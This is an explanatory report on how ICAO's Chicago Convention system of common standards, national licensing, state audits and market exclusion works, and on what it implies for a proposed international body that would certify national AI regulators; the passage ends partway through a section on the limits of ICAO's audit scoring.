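# ICAO and Jurisdictional Certification as a Model for AI Oversight

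## How airlines fly abroad without a world licensing authority

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Its 193 member states use it to agree on technical rules for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control, and its auditors check how well each state supervises its own aviation. Neither ICAO nor any other world body licenses airlines. Each country licenses its own, and other countries let those airlines in as long as they trust the licensing country's supervision.

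In 2023 a group of researchers proposed overseeing advanced artificial intelligence in the way aviation is overseen. An international body would examine national AI regulators instead of AI companies, and countries would close their markets to AI from jurisdictions whose regulators fell short. The proposal borrows so heavily from aviation that it is hard to judge without knowing fairly precisely how aviation oversight works.

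### Who checked the aircraft

When a Kenyan airline flies a Kenyan-registered aircraft from Nairobi to London, Kenya is responsible for the aircraft's certification and the pilots' qualifications. Nobody in London certified the aircraft or examined the pilots. This arrangement comes from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, which governments signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944.

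An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17), and only one state can validly register it at a time (Article 18). That state must issue the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness or validate one issued by another state (Article 31). It must do the same for the licences of the pilots and other operating crew (Article 32). The aircraft must carry all these documents, along with its registration certificate and a journey log book (Article 29).

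When the aircraft lands, British officials may search it and inspect the papers, provided they cause no unreasonable delay (Article 16 of the Chicago Convention). They ordinarily cannot require the pilots to pass a British exam, because Article 33 obliges every member state to recognise the certificates and licences of the state of registry if the requirements behind them equal or exceed ICAO's minimum standards.

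Britain is obliged to recognise a Kenyan licence only if it meets the common minimum. If an aircraft failed some part of an international standard when its state certified it, the certificate must list the failures (Article 39), and the aircraft may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters (Article 40). The same rule applies to pilots whose licences fall short.

Article 33 covers aircraft and people, but not the airline as a company. Kenya's civil aviation authority supervises the company. ICAO's auditors do not audit airlines or airports, as the aviation specialists David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in their chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what AI policy might learn from older institutions. The British government decides whether the airline may serve London.

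### The bargain of 1944

The British government has that choice because, under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, an airline may run a scheduled international service over or into a state only with that state's permission and on its terms. So the Kenyan airline needs consent from Britain and from every state along the route, though some states give blanket permission to overfly through a separate transit agreement that the Chicago conference drew up on the same day. Under Article 5, unscheduled flights such as charters mostly need no prior permission.

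States have kept this control. They still exchange the right to run scheduled services mostly through bilateral agreements, and Microsoft's publication describes the resulting patchwork as arguably too protectionist. In December 2025, ICAO restated that states control their own airspace, including the power to designate routes, restrict or prohibit flying over certain areas, and decide what air traffic services to provide.

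Under the Chicago Convention, each state keeps control over entry to its airspace but accepts some limits on how it uses that control. It must apply its rules on entry and flight to the aircraft of all member states without regard to nationality (Article 11), keep its own rules of the air as close as it can to the common ones (Article 12), and grant the recognition that Article 33 requires. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, the common rules apply. Much of the convention's wording is loose. In Article 37, for instance, states promise to collaborate towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity", which leaves a reluctant government plenty of room to deviate.

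The bargain also has a large and deliberate exception. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, from the Convention's rules for civil aircraft. A state aircraft may not cross a border without special authorisation, and the only safety duty that governments accepted for their own fleets was to have "due regard" for civil aircraft when writing the rules for them. The treaty probably could not have been agreed without this exclusion, because the delegates met during a world war and few of their governments would have put their air forces under common rules to get a passenger network.

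### What ICAO can and cannot do

Every member state has one vote in ICAO's Assembly, which normally meets every three years, approves the budget and elects the Council. The Council is the standing governing body and adopts the standards. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts whom states nominate and the Council appoints, works out what the standards should contain. The Secretariat is the professional staff under a Secretary General, and its members may not take instructions from any government.

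ICAO announced in June 2026 that the Council would grow from 36 states to 40 and the Commission from 19 members to 21. On 20 November the Assembly filled the new Council seats with Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported. The change took almost ten years. States signed the two amendments in October 2016, each needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador deposited the last of them on 12 June 2026. That delay suggests a treaty body could struggle to keep pace with AI, but ICAO's technical standards do not go through treaty amendment, and the Council can adopt one by a two-thirds vote.

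None of these organs can license a pilot, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. ICAO "is not a global regulator", according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), and it cannot close a route or a country's airspace. When safety fears arose over the Boeing 737 MAX, individual states were responsible for grounding the aircraft. ICAO tells members of the public who complain to it that interpreting and applying its standards is a sovereign responsibility of states, and refers them to the national authority.

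When asked whether states can sanction one another through it, ICAO points to two provisions in the procedure for settling disputes between states. The Assembly may suspend the voting power of a state in default (Article 88). Every member state has also undertaken to keep an airline out of its airspace if the Council finds that the airline is defying a final decision in a dispute (Article 87). This comes close to a worldwide ban, but the states impose it. Such cases seldom arise, since governments bring few disputes to ICAO and the Council adjudicates even fewer.

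Article 54 of the Chicago Convention requires the ICAO Council to report any breach of the treaty to the member states, and also to the Assembly if the offending state does nothing within a reasonable time. A report carries no penalty, but it matters a good deal because it goes to the governments that control the airspace and the airports.

### How the parts connect

The system built on this treaty has four parts, which only make sense in this order: common standards, national licensing, an audit of each state, and refusal of entry.

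Because states share common standards, Britain does not have to compare Kenyan aviation law with its own clause by clause. ICAO's Council adopts the standards, and each state either writes them into national law or formally notifies ICAO of a "difference", meaning that its own rule departs from the standard. Kenya's authority then licenses and inspects under Kenyan law. Article 33 obliges Britain to accept Kenyan licences if they meet the minimum, but Britain cannot tell from a licence whether the office that issued it has any competent inspectors. To check this, ICAO later added audits, in which it examines the Kenyan authority and publishes the findings. If the findings are bad, Britain can refuse or restrict entry, a power it kept in 1944.

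If any one part of this system were missing, the others would lose much of their point. Without the audit, a cautious government would have to inspect every foreign regulator itself. The United States does inspect foreign regulators, but few countries could afford to. If states couldn't refuse foreign airlines, a bad audit would cause a state some embarrassment, but its airlines would keep flying. According to Microsoft's chapter on ICAO, the threat of refusal also gives a state that has notified a difference from the standards a motive to comply eventually, because other states may use the difference as grounds to withhold approval from its airlines.

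States that trust each other highly go further than the treaty requires. The United States and the European Union have agreed that their aviation rules are compatible enough for each to accept the other's approvals and findings of compliance.

In another chapter of the Microsoft collection, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that leaving enforcement to outsiders can be a powerful tool for an international organisation, but only if those outsiders have clear reasons of their own to punish. The aviation arrangement depends on this condition and mostly meets it. A government that admits a badly supervised airline endangers its own travellers and its own residents under the flight path. The penalty also hurts, at least when it comes from a market as large as the American or European one.

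### Certifying states, firms or products

Three things could be certified on the Nairobi flight: the aircraft (a product), the airline (a firm), and Kenya's system for supervising both. Kenya certifies the aircraft and the airline, while the international check is of Kenya's supervisory system. This kind of check is called jurisdictional certification, an international finding that a state's regulatory system meets a standard. The word "certification" comes from the AI proposal and fits aviation a little loosely, since ICAO publishes audit results and warnings but doesn't issue certificates to states.

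An international body could instead license firms directly. That would make it a world regulator, with its own inspectors inside companies and the power to stop them operating. Civil aviation has no such regulator. Private schemes check firms across borders. For example, more than forty organisations audit companies against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber. A timber company that fails an audit loses the label and perhaps a better price, but it can generally keep selling wood.

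Or the body could inspect facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Its inspectors visit sites, take samples, monitor by remote video and check a state's accounts of its material. If they detect a violation, the agency can refer the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993. Morse argues that states accepted this much intrusion in exchange for nuclear technology that they could not otherwise get.

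The main argument for certifying states is that it keeps foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the AI proposal, suggests that some governments used the IAEA to learn technical secrets and that states with leading AI companies will fear the same from international inspectors. Fewer outsiders see sensitive information if national regulators deal with the companies and the international body deals with the regulators. A national regulator can also act on a violation faster than a council of states can. But an international auditor who examines only the regulator learns no more about the companies than the regulator knows, so a state with good laws and a timid regulator could look better from outside than it is.

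### The proposal for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify that a state has adopted agreed minimum standards for civilian AI and can reliably enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to them. Enforcing these trade bans could itself be a condition of certification. The scheme would cover all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, much as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. This line may be harder to hold than the one in Article 3 of the Convention, because one AI model can serve an army and a hospital at the same time, whereas an aircraft is either on police duty or not.

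The main target is frontier AI, which Trager and colleagues define as models that are trained on broad data at large scale to be useful for many kinds of task, and that are capable enough to pose significant risks to public safety. The first criterion can be checked against records of how a model was trained, but the second requires a judgement about danger, and they acknowledge that the abilities of such models can be hard to predict. A regulator therefore cannot use size alone to decide which models are covered.

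The argument for international oversight dates from 2023, but its main premises, which concern how AI spreads, still hold in late 2026. People in one country use models from another every day, through the developer's online service or by downloading open weights, the trained parameters that some developers publish for anyone to run. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, so many people who could never have built a model can use a published or stolen copy. The harm can also occur far from the developer. Trager and colleagues give the examples of a biological agent designed with AI in one place and released far away, and of propaganda or fraudulent messages aimed at people in any country. A government can regulate its own developers strictly and still be exposed to harm from models built elsewhere, and it may hesitate to be strict if it expects laxer countries to pull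 ahead.

Kenya and Britain are also exposed to each other's mistakes, but aircraft have to land somewhere. Under Article 10 of the Chicago Convention, Britain can require an arriving aircraft to land at an airport Britain chooses, where officials can check its documents. An AI model can reach British users over the internet without passing through a similar checkpoint.

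## How ICAO standards are written and become national law

Before Britain can accept a Kenyan licence, the two countries need a common minimum to measure it against. ICAO sets out that minimum in more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs), which are in the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and six sets of companion procedures. A standard is a specification that states consider necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight and undertake to conform to. A recommended practice is one they consider desirable and undertake only to try to conform to. Standards use the verb "shall" and recommended practices use "should". In ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), for example, a collision-avoidance device "shall" measure the range and bearing of nearby aircraft, while the display of other traffic "should" not make it harder for pilots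 to spot the threat.

### A collision-avoidance standard from draft to law

Those proposals concerned the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), a device that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft without help from the ground. If another aircraft comes too close, the device tells the pilot to climb or descend. The world standard largely followed a rule that one powerful state, the United States, had already tried out on its own airlines. According to ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003), the American regulator announced in August 1987 that it intended to require the device, and set a final deadline of 30 December 1993 for aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers. ICAO added technical specifications to its annexes in November 1995. A year later it added a rule that large aircraft everywhere must carry the device from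 January 2003, nine years after the American deadline.

The 2020 proposals would admit a newer design, ACAS X, which uses a numerical table optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace to decide when to warn the pilot. Ideas for new standards come from accident investigators, the ICAO Assembly, regional bodies, individual states and industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. An expert group then drafts the text. ICAO's Surveillance Panel drafted the ACAS X proposals, and the Air Navigation Commission gave them a preliminary review on 5 March 2020. On 8 April ICAO sent the draft to every member state and to interested international organisations, giving them six months to comment.

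The panel printed its reasons in a box beneath each change. In one box, it admitted a mistake in the existing standard. For one type of transponder, the standard required the probability of tracking a nonexistent aircraft to be below one in a million. While drafting the ACAS X rules, the experts had found this figure was wrong for the equipment in service, and they proposed one in a thousand.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) records that 51 states and six organisations replied, so roughly three-quarters of the membership did not. Most of the comments were supportive. The Commission incorporated some of them at its final review on 25 February 2021, and the Council adopted the amendment on 7 March 2022, just over two years after the first review.

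Article 37 of the Chicago Convention lists the subjects on which ICAO may set standards, Article 54 makes the Council responsible for adopting them, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote. For the ACAS X amendment, that meant 24 of the 36 states then on the Council. Under Article 90, an amendment takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval first. ICAO set 18 July 2022 as the deadline for disapproving the ACAS X amendment and told governments that it would treat silence as the absence of disapproval. To stop the amendment, 97 governments would have had to register their disapproval.

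The amendment took effect that day, but states were not expected to follow it until 3 November 2022, when it became applicable. The gap gives governments time to change their own rules, and it can be much longer. On 23 June 2025, the Council adopted an amendment on safety management, the organised search for hazards that airlines and other aviation companies must carry out before accidents happen. It was expected to become applicable on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Safety Management*. States have until 23 November 2028 to apply new rules on accident investigation, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*.

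The last step happens at the national level, as when Tanzania's regulator issued a circular on the safety management amendment in March 2026. TCAA's *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* (2026) notified the companies concerned that the country had adopted the amendment and explained the main changes.

### Who supplies the expertise

The governments that vote in the Council do not write the technical text. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, the Commission's members act independently of the states that nominated them, and people from industry attend as observers. The panels below the Commission include both government and industry specialists. Organizations outside ICAO publish much of the detail. For the full specification of ACAS X, the ICAO draft refers engineers to documents from RTCA and EUROCAE, an American and a European body that write technical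 standards for aviation equipment.

Industry therefore has much more influence early in the process than at the end. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2016), described working on an issue first through the panels, because the Commission's final review leaves no room for major changes. Industry also cannot force a decision. In 2025 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, asked ICAO's Assembly to let airline pilots fly until 67 if the other pilot is under 65. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 24* (2025) shows that states found the medical evidence inconclusive and sent the question back to expert groups.

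### Differences: loophole or transparency

Article 38 requires states to notify ICAO of differences between their national rules and its standards. This duty is separate from the right to disapprove, and it does not cover recommended practices, though the Assembly has urged states to report differences from those too. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: the national rule is stricter than the standard, it achieves the same end by other means, or it is less protective or missing. A long list of differences therefore does not necessarily mean poor safety.

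Article 38 of the Chicago Convention can easily be read as a loophole, because it lets a government release itself from a standard by notifying ICAO that its own practice differs. The government needs nobody's approval, and Article 38 sets no date by which it must comply. The convention's predecessor, the Paris Convention of 1919, had binding annexes. ICAO itself describes its standards as having only "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference.

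The legal scholar Jianyun Huang defends the arrangement in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), arguing that this modest duty of disclosure achieved near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards without sanctions because states could see what their peers were doing. The argument has considerable merit. A government that can opt out of one clause has little reason to fight the whole amendment, so the Council can adopt standards that some members cannot yet meet. The European Union (2026) took a typical position in March on a forthcoming amendment. It would register no disapproval, would comply, and would have a difference notified where EU law still departed from the new text.

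But other states can react only to differences they can see, and the record is patchy. By 2024, 188 of ICAO's 193 member states had notified differences through its electronic filing system (ICAO, 2025). That count includes any state that has used the system, even if its entries are years out of date. In its 2022 letter on ACAS X, ICAO reminded governments that its Assembly and Council had repeatedly found the timeliness of notifications "not entirely satisfactory". Article 38 gives a state sixty days from the adoption of an amendment to report a difference, but in the same letter ICAO asked for reports by 3 October, almost seven months after adoption.

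The most detailed figures are for Annex 9, which covers border formalities rather than flight safety, so they may exaggerate the problem. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Frederick, 2018) reported that ICAO's letters about amendments to this annex drew fewer than 50 responses. Of the 21 states in ICAO's North American, Central American and Caribbean region, 12 had not started filling in the electronic checklist. For many countries, ICAO did not know whether most of the annex was in force.

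Neglect seems a more likely cause than concealment. Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013) attributed the problem to a lack of training and clear instructions, and ICAO still listed shortages of money, staff and training twelve years later. A state that complies in full can look the same from outside as one that has never checked whether it complies, which is one reason ICAO also audits states.

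On this evidence, Huang's argument explains why states accept ICAO's standards better than why they follow them. The threat that other countries will refuse their airlines probably does more to make states comply.

### Whether AI standards could keep up

An international AI body could copy this whole process, but it may be too slow for AI. ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption. Even minor changes can take longer. According to ICAO's *Amendment No. 4 to the Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2025), changes that followed from an improved definition of "meteorological authority" went to the Commission in November 2022 and became applicable in November 2025. An AI rule may need revising before a consultation period as long as ICAO's would have ended. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites researchers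 who want the computing thresholds that trigger oversight reviewed as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation.

ICAO can move faster when it has to. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided although both carried a collision avoidance system (ACAS), because one crew obeyed the air traffic controller instead of ACAS. ICAO (2003) records that the Council adopted a new standard on pilots' ACAS instructions and training on 13 March 2003, applicable that November. In May 2003 ICAO also changed its procedures so that pilots must follow ACAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. However, ICAO also notes a near collision of the same kind in January 2001, which had not led to such a rule.

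ICAO's division of labour with RTCA and EUROCAE may be more useful for AI oversight than the emergency route. A treaty body could adopt a general duty, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and leave the test methods to a technical body that can revise them in weeks. Trager and colleagues similarly suggest that the IAIO might be more agile as a private body or a public-private partnership, though they acknowledge that governments tend to see private standard setters as less legitimate. Even in aviation, the two layers are not always well coordinated. EUROCAE (2025), together with RTCA and two other bodies, asked ICAO for closer coordination to prevent duplication and speed up adoption.

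A government can always act alone instead of waiting for ICAO. After a cabin fire, probably from a lithium battery, destroyed an aircraft, South Korea changed its own rules and then asked the 2025 Assembly for global ones. States there agreed that prompt action has to be balanced against harmonisation. IATA complains in Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly* that the long cycle from adoption to application itself leads to exemptions and national differences.

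### Whether states agree on what is safe

The speed of standard-setting would matter less if everyone knew what to put in the standards. The ACAS X experts agreed that the goal was to reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision, and they had a simulation, used in earlier studies, to estimate it. The simulation indicated that the new design would cut that probability by about 20 per cent.

AI has no equivalent yet. As of early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers did not know how to make evaluations of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result significantly, and no one can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said evaluations could not serve as a certificate of safety. Some researchers look for tests that would convince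 policymakers a model is dangerous, while others want developers to show that it is safe. The thresholds in proposals for international agreements differ by a factor of ten thousand.

National AI laws give an international body little common ground to codify. In July 2026 Völkerrechtsblog described three different approaches. The EU AI Act applies only within the Union and has not yet influenced practice elsewhere as much as hoped. The United States has a patchwork of state laws, sectoral rules and voluntary commitments, with no federal framework. China has rules for particular uses but no comprehensive statute. China formally proposed an international AI organisation in 2025, but states have not agreed on safety standards that such an organisation could apply. For ACAS, ICAO was able to build on an American rule already in operation. The nearest counterpart in AI is the EU AI Act, which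 is only partly in force.

States may not need to agree on everything. Trager and colleagues propose minimum standards limited to threats to public safety, where they think governments' interests overlap most. Aviation's safety management rules take another approach. They require a company to look for hazards and control them, but do not list every hazard in advance. An AI standard like this could be written now, but it would be harder to enforce, because a developer can follow a careful procedure and still release a dangerous model.

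### Whether writing a standard gives secrets away

ICAO could print its reasons under every clause because they were safe to share. In AI, the knowledge needed to write a good standard may be what a developer most wants to hide. Trager and colleagues observe that a few private companies hold most of the expertise, and they point to ICAO's Commission and panels as a way to draw on it. Information given to such a panel could be very valuable to a competitor or a rival government. Their example is an algorithmic advance that makes computing ten times more efficient. A regulator would want to know about it because it changes what a developer can build below a given threshold, but sharing it with an international body could make it known to everyone.

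Not every standard carries this risk. Trager and colleagues expect that tests for bias, or for whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, would need little proprietary knowledge. A regulator could also estimate how efficient algorithms have become, without seeing them, by comparing the computing power used to train models with the models' scores on standard tests.

For the harder cases, the proposal borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had to persuade governments to share intelligence about nuclear sites. Informed states could privately brief the head of the organisation and a few staff, under confidentiality agreements and with penalties for leaks. Alternatively, a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it.

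National regulators act as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall," protecting what they learn from inspecting companies. The firewall is less useful in standard setting, because somebody has to explain to the other states why the rule should change. Private briefings depend on a director whom the powerful states trust, and the United States and China would have to trust the same person. Issuing a standard without an explanation is weaker still. Trager and colleagues concede that it may be less effective at motivating change, and it also removes the check that consultation provides. The ACAS X panel could see what a figure was for, which allowed it to find that the figure was wrong by a factor of a thousand. A government that receives an unexplained threshold from a rival can't tell whether it reflects a real danger, a mistake or an attempt to hold back the rival's competitors.

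Trager and colleagues expect these measures to ease the problem but not fully solve it. As a fallback, they propose that states unwilling to share what they know set and monitor standards separately from the IAIO. Those states would probably be the ones with the most advanced developers, whose models the IAIO is mainly meant to cover.

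## How ICAO audits national aviation regulators

For its first half-century, ICAO wrote standards and helped states apply them, but it had no universal programme for checking that they did. In 1999 it launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) said it acted then because the number of accidents had risen in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and growing traffic threatened to push the number higher.

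At first the audits covered crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes in 2005, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which reviews the programme's work from 2022 to 2024. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, and those 187 states oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. It had not audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen.

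ICAO's early audits ran in cycles, so its information about a state could become outdated between audits. In 2010 the Assembly agreed to add continuous monitoring, which began in January 2013 after a two-year transition. States now supply information through an online system between audits. ICAO uses this information, past audit results and the amount of aviation in each country to decide where to send its auditors next.

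### Eight things a regulator needs

ICAO divides a state's safety oversight into eight critical elements. The table gives an example of each, with the element's average score in 2014 and 2024 across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | Example | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law lets inspectors enter an airline's hangar and read its records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
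| 2. Specific operating regulations | A rule limits the hours an air traffic controller may work | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | An aviation authority exists and has enough money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Airworthiness inspectors receive initial training and regular refreshers | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Inspectors have an up-to-date checklist and transport to the airport | 63.8 | 71.7 |
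| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval | The authority checks that a new airline meets the rules before letting it fly | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Inspectors keep going back to the airline to see that it still meets the rules | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | The authority fines or suspends an airline that leaves a fault uncorrected | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Little in the list is peculiar to aircraft, and an AI regulator would need much the same things.

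The first five elements, which ICAO calls "establishment" elements, cover what a state has to set up. The other three, the "implementation" elements, cover what the state does with it. Over the decade, the average score rose by 9.6 points for the first five and by about 3.7 for the last three. Governments improved their laws and inspector training much faster than they improved at making airlines fix faults.

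This is probably because the early elements are easier to acquire. A government can adapt another country's regulations, and ICAO found improvement among states that had done so. Surveillance needs experienced inspectors year-round. About 45 per cent of states cannot be sure of attracting and keeping enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays better. ICAO considers this shortage the main obstacle to effective oversight.

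### From questionnaire to score

A state agrees to the audits by signing a memorandum of understanding with ICAO. It fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity, and ICAO uses the answers to decide how long the audit will last and which specialists to send. In *CAO Audit Mission launches USOAP-CMA in Ethiopia*, Thome (2026) reported on a visit to the Ethiopian Civil Aviation Authority that began on 14 October 2026 and was due to end on 27 October.

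Many of the auditors work for other countries' regulators. At the end of 2024, ICAO had 114 qualified people on its roster, and 31 states and the European Union's aviation safety agency were lending it experts for short periods.

The team works through a standard set of protocol questions, of which there were 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight audit areas, such as airworthiness or aerodromes. Some questions do not apply to every country. For example, a country that builds no aircraft does not need a system for approving aircraft factories.

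The state must prove that it complies. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, they mark the question "not satisfactory", with no partial credit, and issue a finding. The state then draws up a corrective action plan. To close a finding, the state must resolve every deficiency described in it, and ICAO must verify the evidence.

If the remedy is a new law or a written procedure, ICAO can usually verify it from its headquarters. For most other remedies it sends a team on an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission, a follow-up visit to check the corrections. Each question that changes status changes the state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation (EI):

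**EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

ICAO calculates an effective implementation score for each critical element, each audit area and the state as a whole. Anyone can look up a state's latest scores by area in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, and compare them with the world average. ICAO shares the audit findings only with member states.

### Nigeria's aerodromes

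Reports of audit results rarely include the number of questions behind the percentage, but it can be calculated for Nigeria's aerodromes. ICAO audited the country in August and September 2023 and sent a validation mission from 15 to 22 April 2026. African Pilot's *Nigerian Airports Take a Major Leap as ICAO Recognises Safety Advancements* (2026), relaying the national airports authority's account, gives 53 unsatisfactory answers in 2023 and a preliminary score of 95.16 per cent in April 2026, a rise of 37.90 points.

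Subtracting the rise from the new score gives 57.26 per cent for 2023. (The article prints 57.5, which does not fit its other figures.) The 53 unsatisfactory answers were therefore 42.74 per cent of the total, so there were 53 ÷ 0.4274 = 124 applicable questions. The two scores follow:

- 2023: 71 ÷ 124 × 100 = 57.26 per cent
- April 2026: 118 ÷ 124 × 100 = 95.16 per cent

Nigeria turned 47 of its 53 failures into passes in less than three years. By then its regulator had also certified all five of the country's international airports, a sign of progress outside the audit.

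The aerodrome score was still preliminary, and such figures can change. In April the airports authority gave Nigeria's overall score as 91.45 per cent, up from about 70 per cent in 2023. *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA* (Omobola, 2026) reported that the figure was 91.30 per cent by November. The aviation minister now wants a score of at least 99 per cent.

### How the world scores

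States scored an average of 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. ICAO gave the Assembly a lower figure for the same date, 67.71 per cent, perhaps because it counted all 187 audited states instead of the 159 in the ten-year comparison. Of the 187 states, 133 scored 60 per cent or more.

When ICAO released its latest Safety Report in July 2026, it put the average for 2025 at 69 per cent. Aviación al Día, a trade news site, gave 69.8 per cent. The only figure for 2026 is a world average of 70.4 per cent, which Nigeria's airports authority compared with its own result in the spring. The improvement is slow whichever figure is used.

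The weakest elements have hardly changed. At the end of 2024, states averaged 57.14 per cent on resolving safety problems and 63.07 per cent on surveillance. In 2026 ICAO again named both among the main weaknesses, along with the shortage of qualified staff. About 40 per cent of states had no working procedure for increasing penalties against an airline that failed to correct its faults in time, and about 45 per cent had not finished setting up a surveillance programme covering all their airlines.

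The averages also hide large differences between regions. In 2024, states in Western and Central Africa averaged 82.6 per cent for legislation, almost as high as the 84.5 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. For resolving safety problems, they averaged 35.7 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent in the European and North Atlantic region.

ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports 20 activities in 2025, with 7 postponements. Auditors issued 2,862 findings that year and closed only 985. Each new finding will need work by the state and then a check by ICAO. The number of new findings doesn't mean that oversight got worse, because the average state fails nearly a third of its questions and one full audit can easily produce two hundred findings.

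### Significant safety concerns

Some failures are too urgent to wait for a state to complete a corrective action plan. ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it despite not meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might let an airline fly abroad without ever having checked its maintenance.

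ICAO can raise a concern during an audit or a validation mission, or remotely through a mandatory information request, which requires the state to supply documents by a deadline. An incomplete or late reply can itself lead to a finding or a significant safety concern. ICAO issued four of these requests between 2022 and 2024.

The state's aviation authority receives the full technical details so that it can correct the problem. Every other member state receives them too and can decide whether to restrict that state's airlines. The state must take immediate measures to remove the risk and report regularly on its progress. ICAO lifts the concern when it has verified evidence that the measures work.

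ICAO raised eleven concerns between 2022 and 2024, and five were resolved in the same period. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the nine dated from 2018, so a finding of immediate risk can evidently remain open for years.

Passengers may struggle to interpret the warning. ICAO defines it in terms of an immediate safety risk, but tells the public it means that the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that there is a particular safety deficiency. ICAO refers travellers with questions about a specific airline to the advice of national or regional authorities.

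### Help for weak regulators

ICAO also helps states correct the problems its auditors find, because publishing a bad score does little for a country that has no inspectors. ICAO's *Annual Report 2025* describes using audit findings to direct that help and to revise the standards.

A team from ICAO's regional office arrived in Nigeria on 16 February 2026, two months before the validation mission, according to *NIGERIA STEPS UP AVIATION SAFETY AS ICAO WACAF ROST ARRIVES* (2026), a notice from the national regulator, NCAA. The Banjul Accord Group Aviation Safety Oversight Organisation, a West African regional body, lent experts before and during the mission, the regulator acknowledged in *NIGERIA RECORDS 91.4% IN AVIATION SAFETY RATING AS ICAO CONCLUDES ICVM AUDIT*.

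ICAO both helps states prepare for its audits and conducts them. This is awkward because, although different teams do the two jobs, both have an interest in a good result. Still, leaving Nigeria to work out the remedies alone would probably have been worse for safety.

Recovery can take much longer than it did in Nigeria. The European Union put Kyrgyzstan's airlines on its list of banned and restricted carriers in 2006. ICAO audited the country in 2023, and in June 2026 the Kyrgyz government announced that the EU had taken all Kyrgyz airlines off the list. Xinhua's *Kyrgyz airlines removed from EU air safety blacklist* (2026) attributes the removal to reforms that strengthened state oversight and brought the national system closer to international standards. The government carried out those reforms itself, and access to the European market gave it a reason to do so.

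A complete national regulator may never make sense for a very small state. Five Eastern Caribbean members of ICAO, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, delegate oversight tasks to a shared body, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. ICAO sent validation missions to the shared authority in 2022 and 2023 instead of visiting each state separately. Each state remains responsible for the result under the Chicago Convention, and it still needs enough staff of its own to deal with the shared authority.

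A government that delegates to a regional body needs to know whether that body is competent. ICAO has developed an assessment for such bodies, using parts of the state audit. It completed the first one under the revised programme in October 2024, for the East African Community's safety agency. Assessments are voluntary, and regional bodies must request and pay for them, so those that most need one may be the least likely to ask. ICAO is working on a simpler fee to make assessments easier to request.

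### Where the audit breaks down

The EI formula gives every question the same weight. Each of Nigeria's 124 aerodrome questions is worth 0.8 percentage points, whether it concerns the safety area at the end of a runway or the filing of training records. A state can therefore raise its score quickly by satisfying the easiest questions first.

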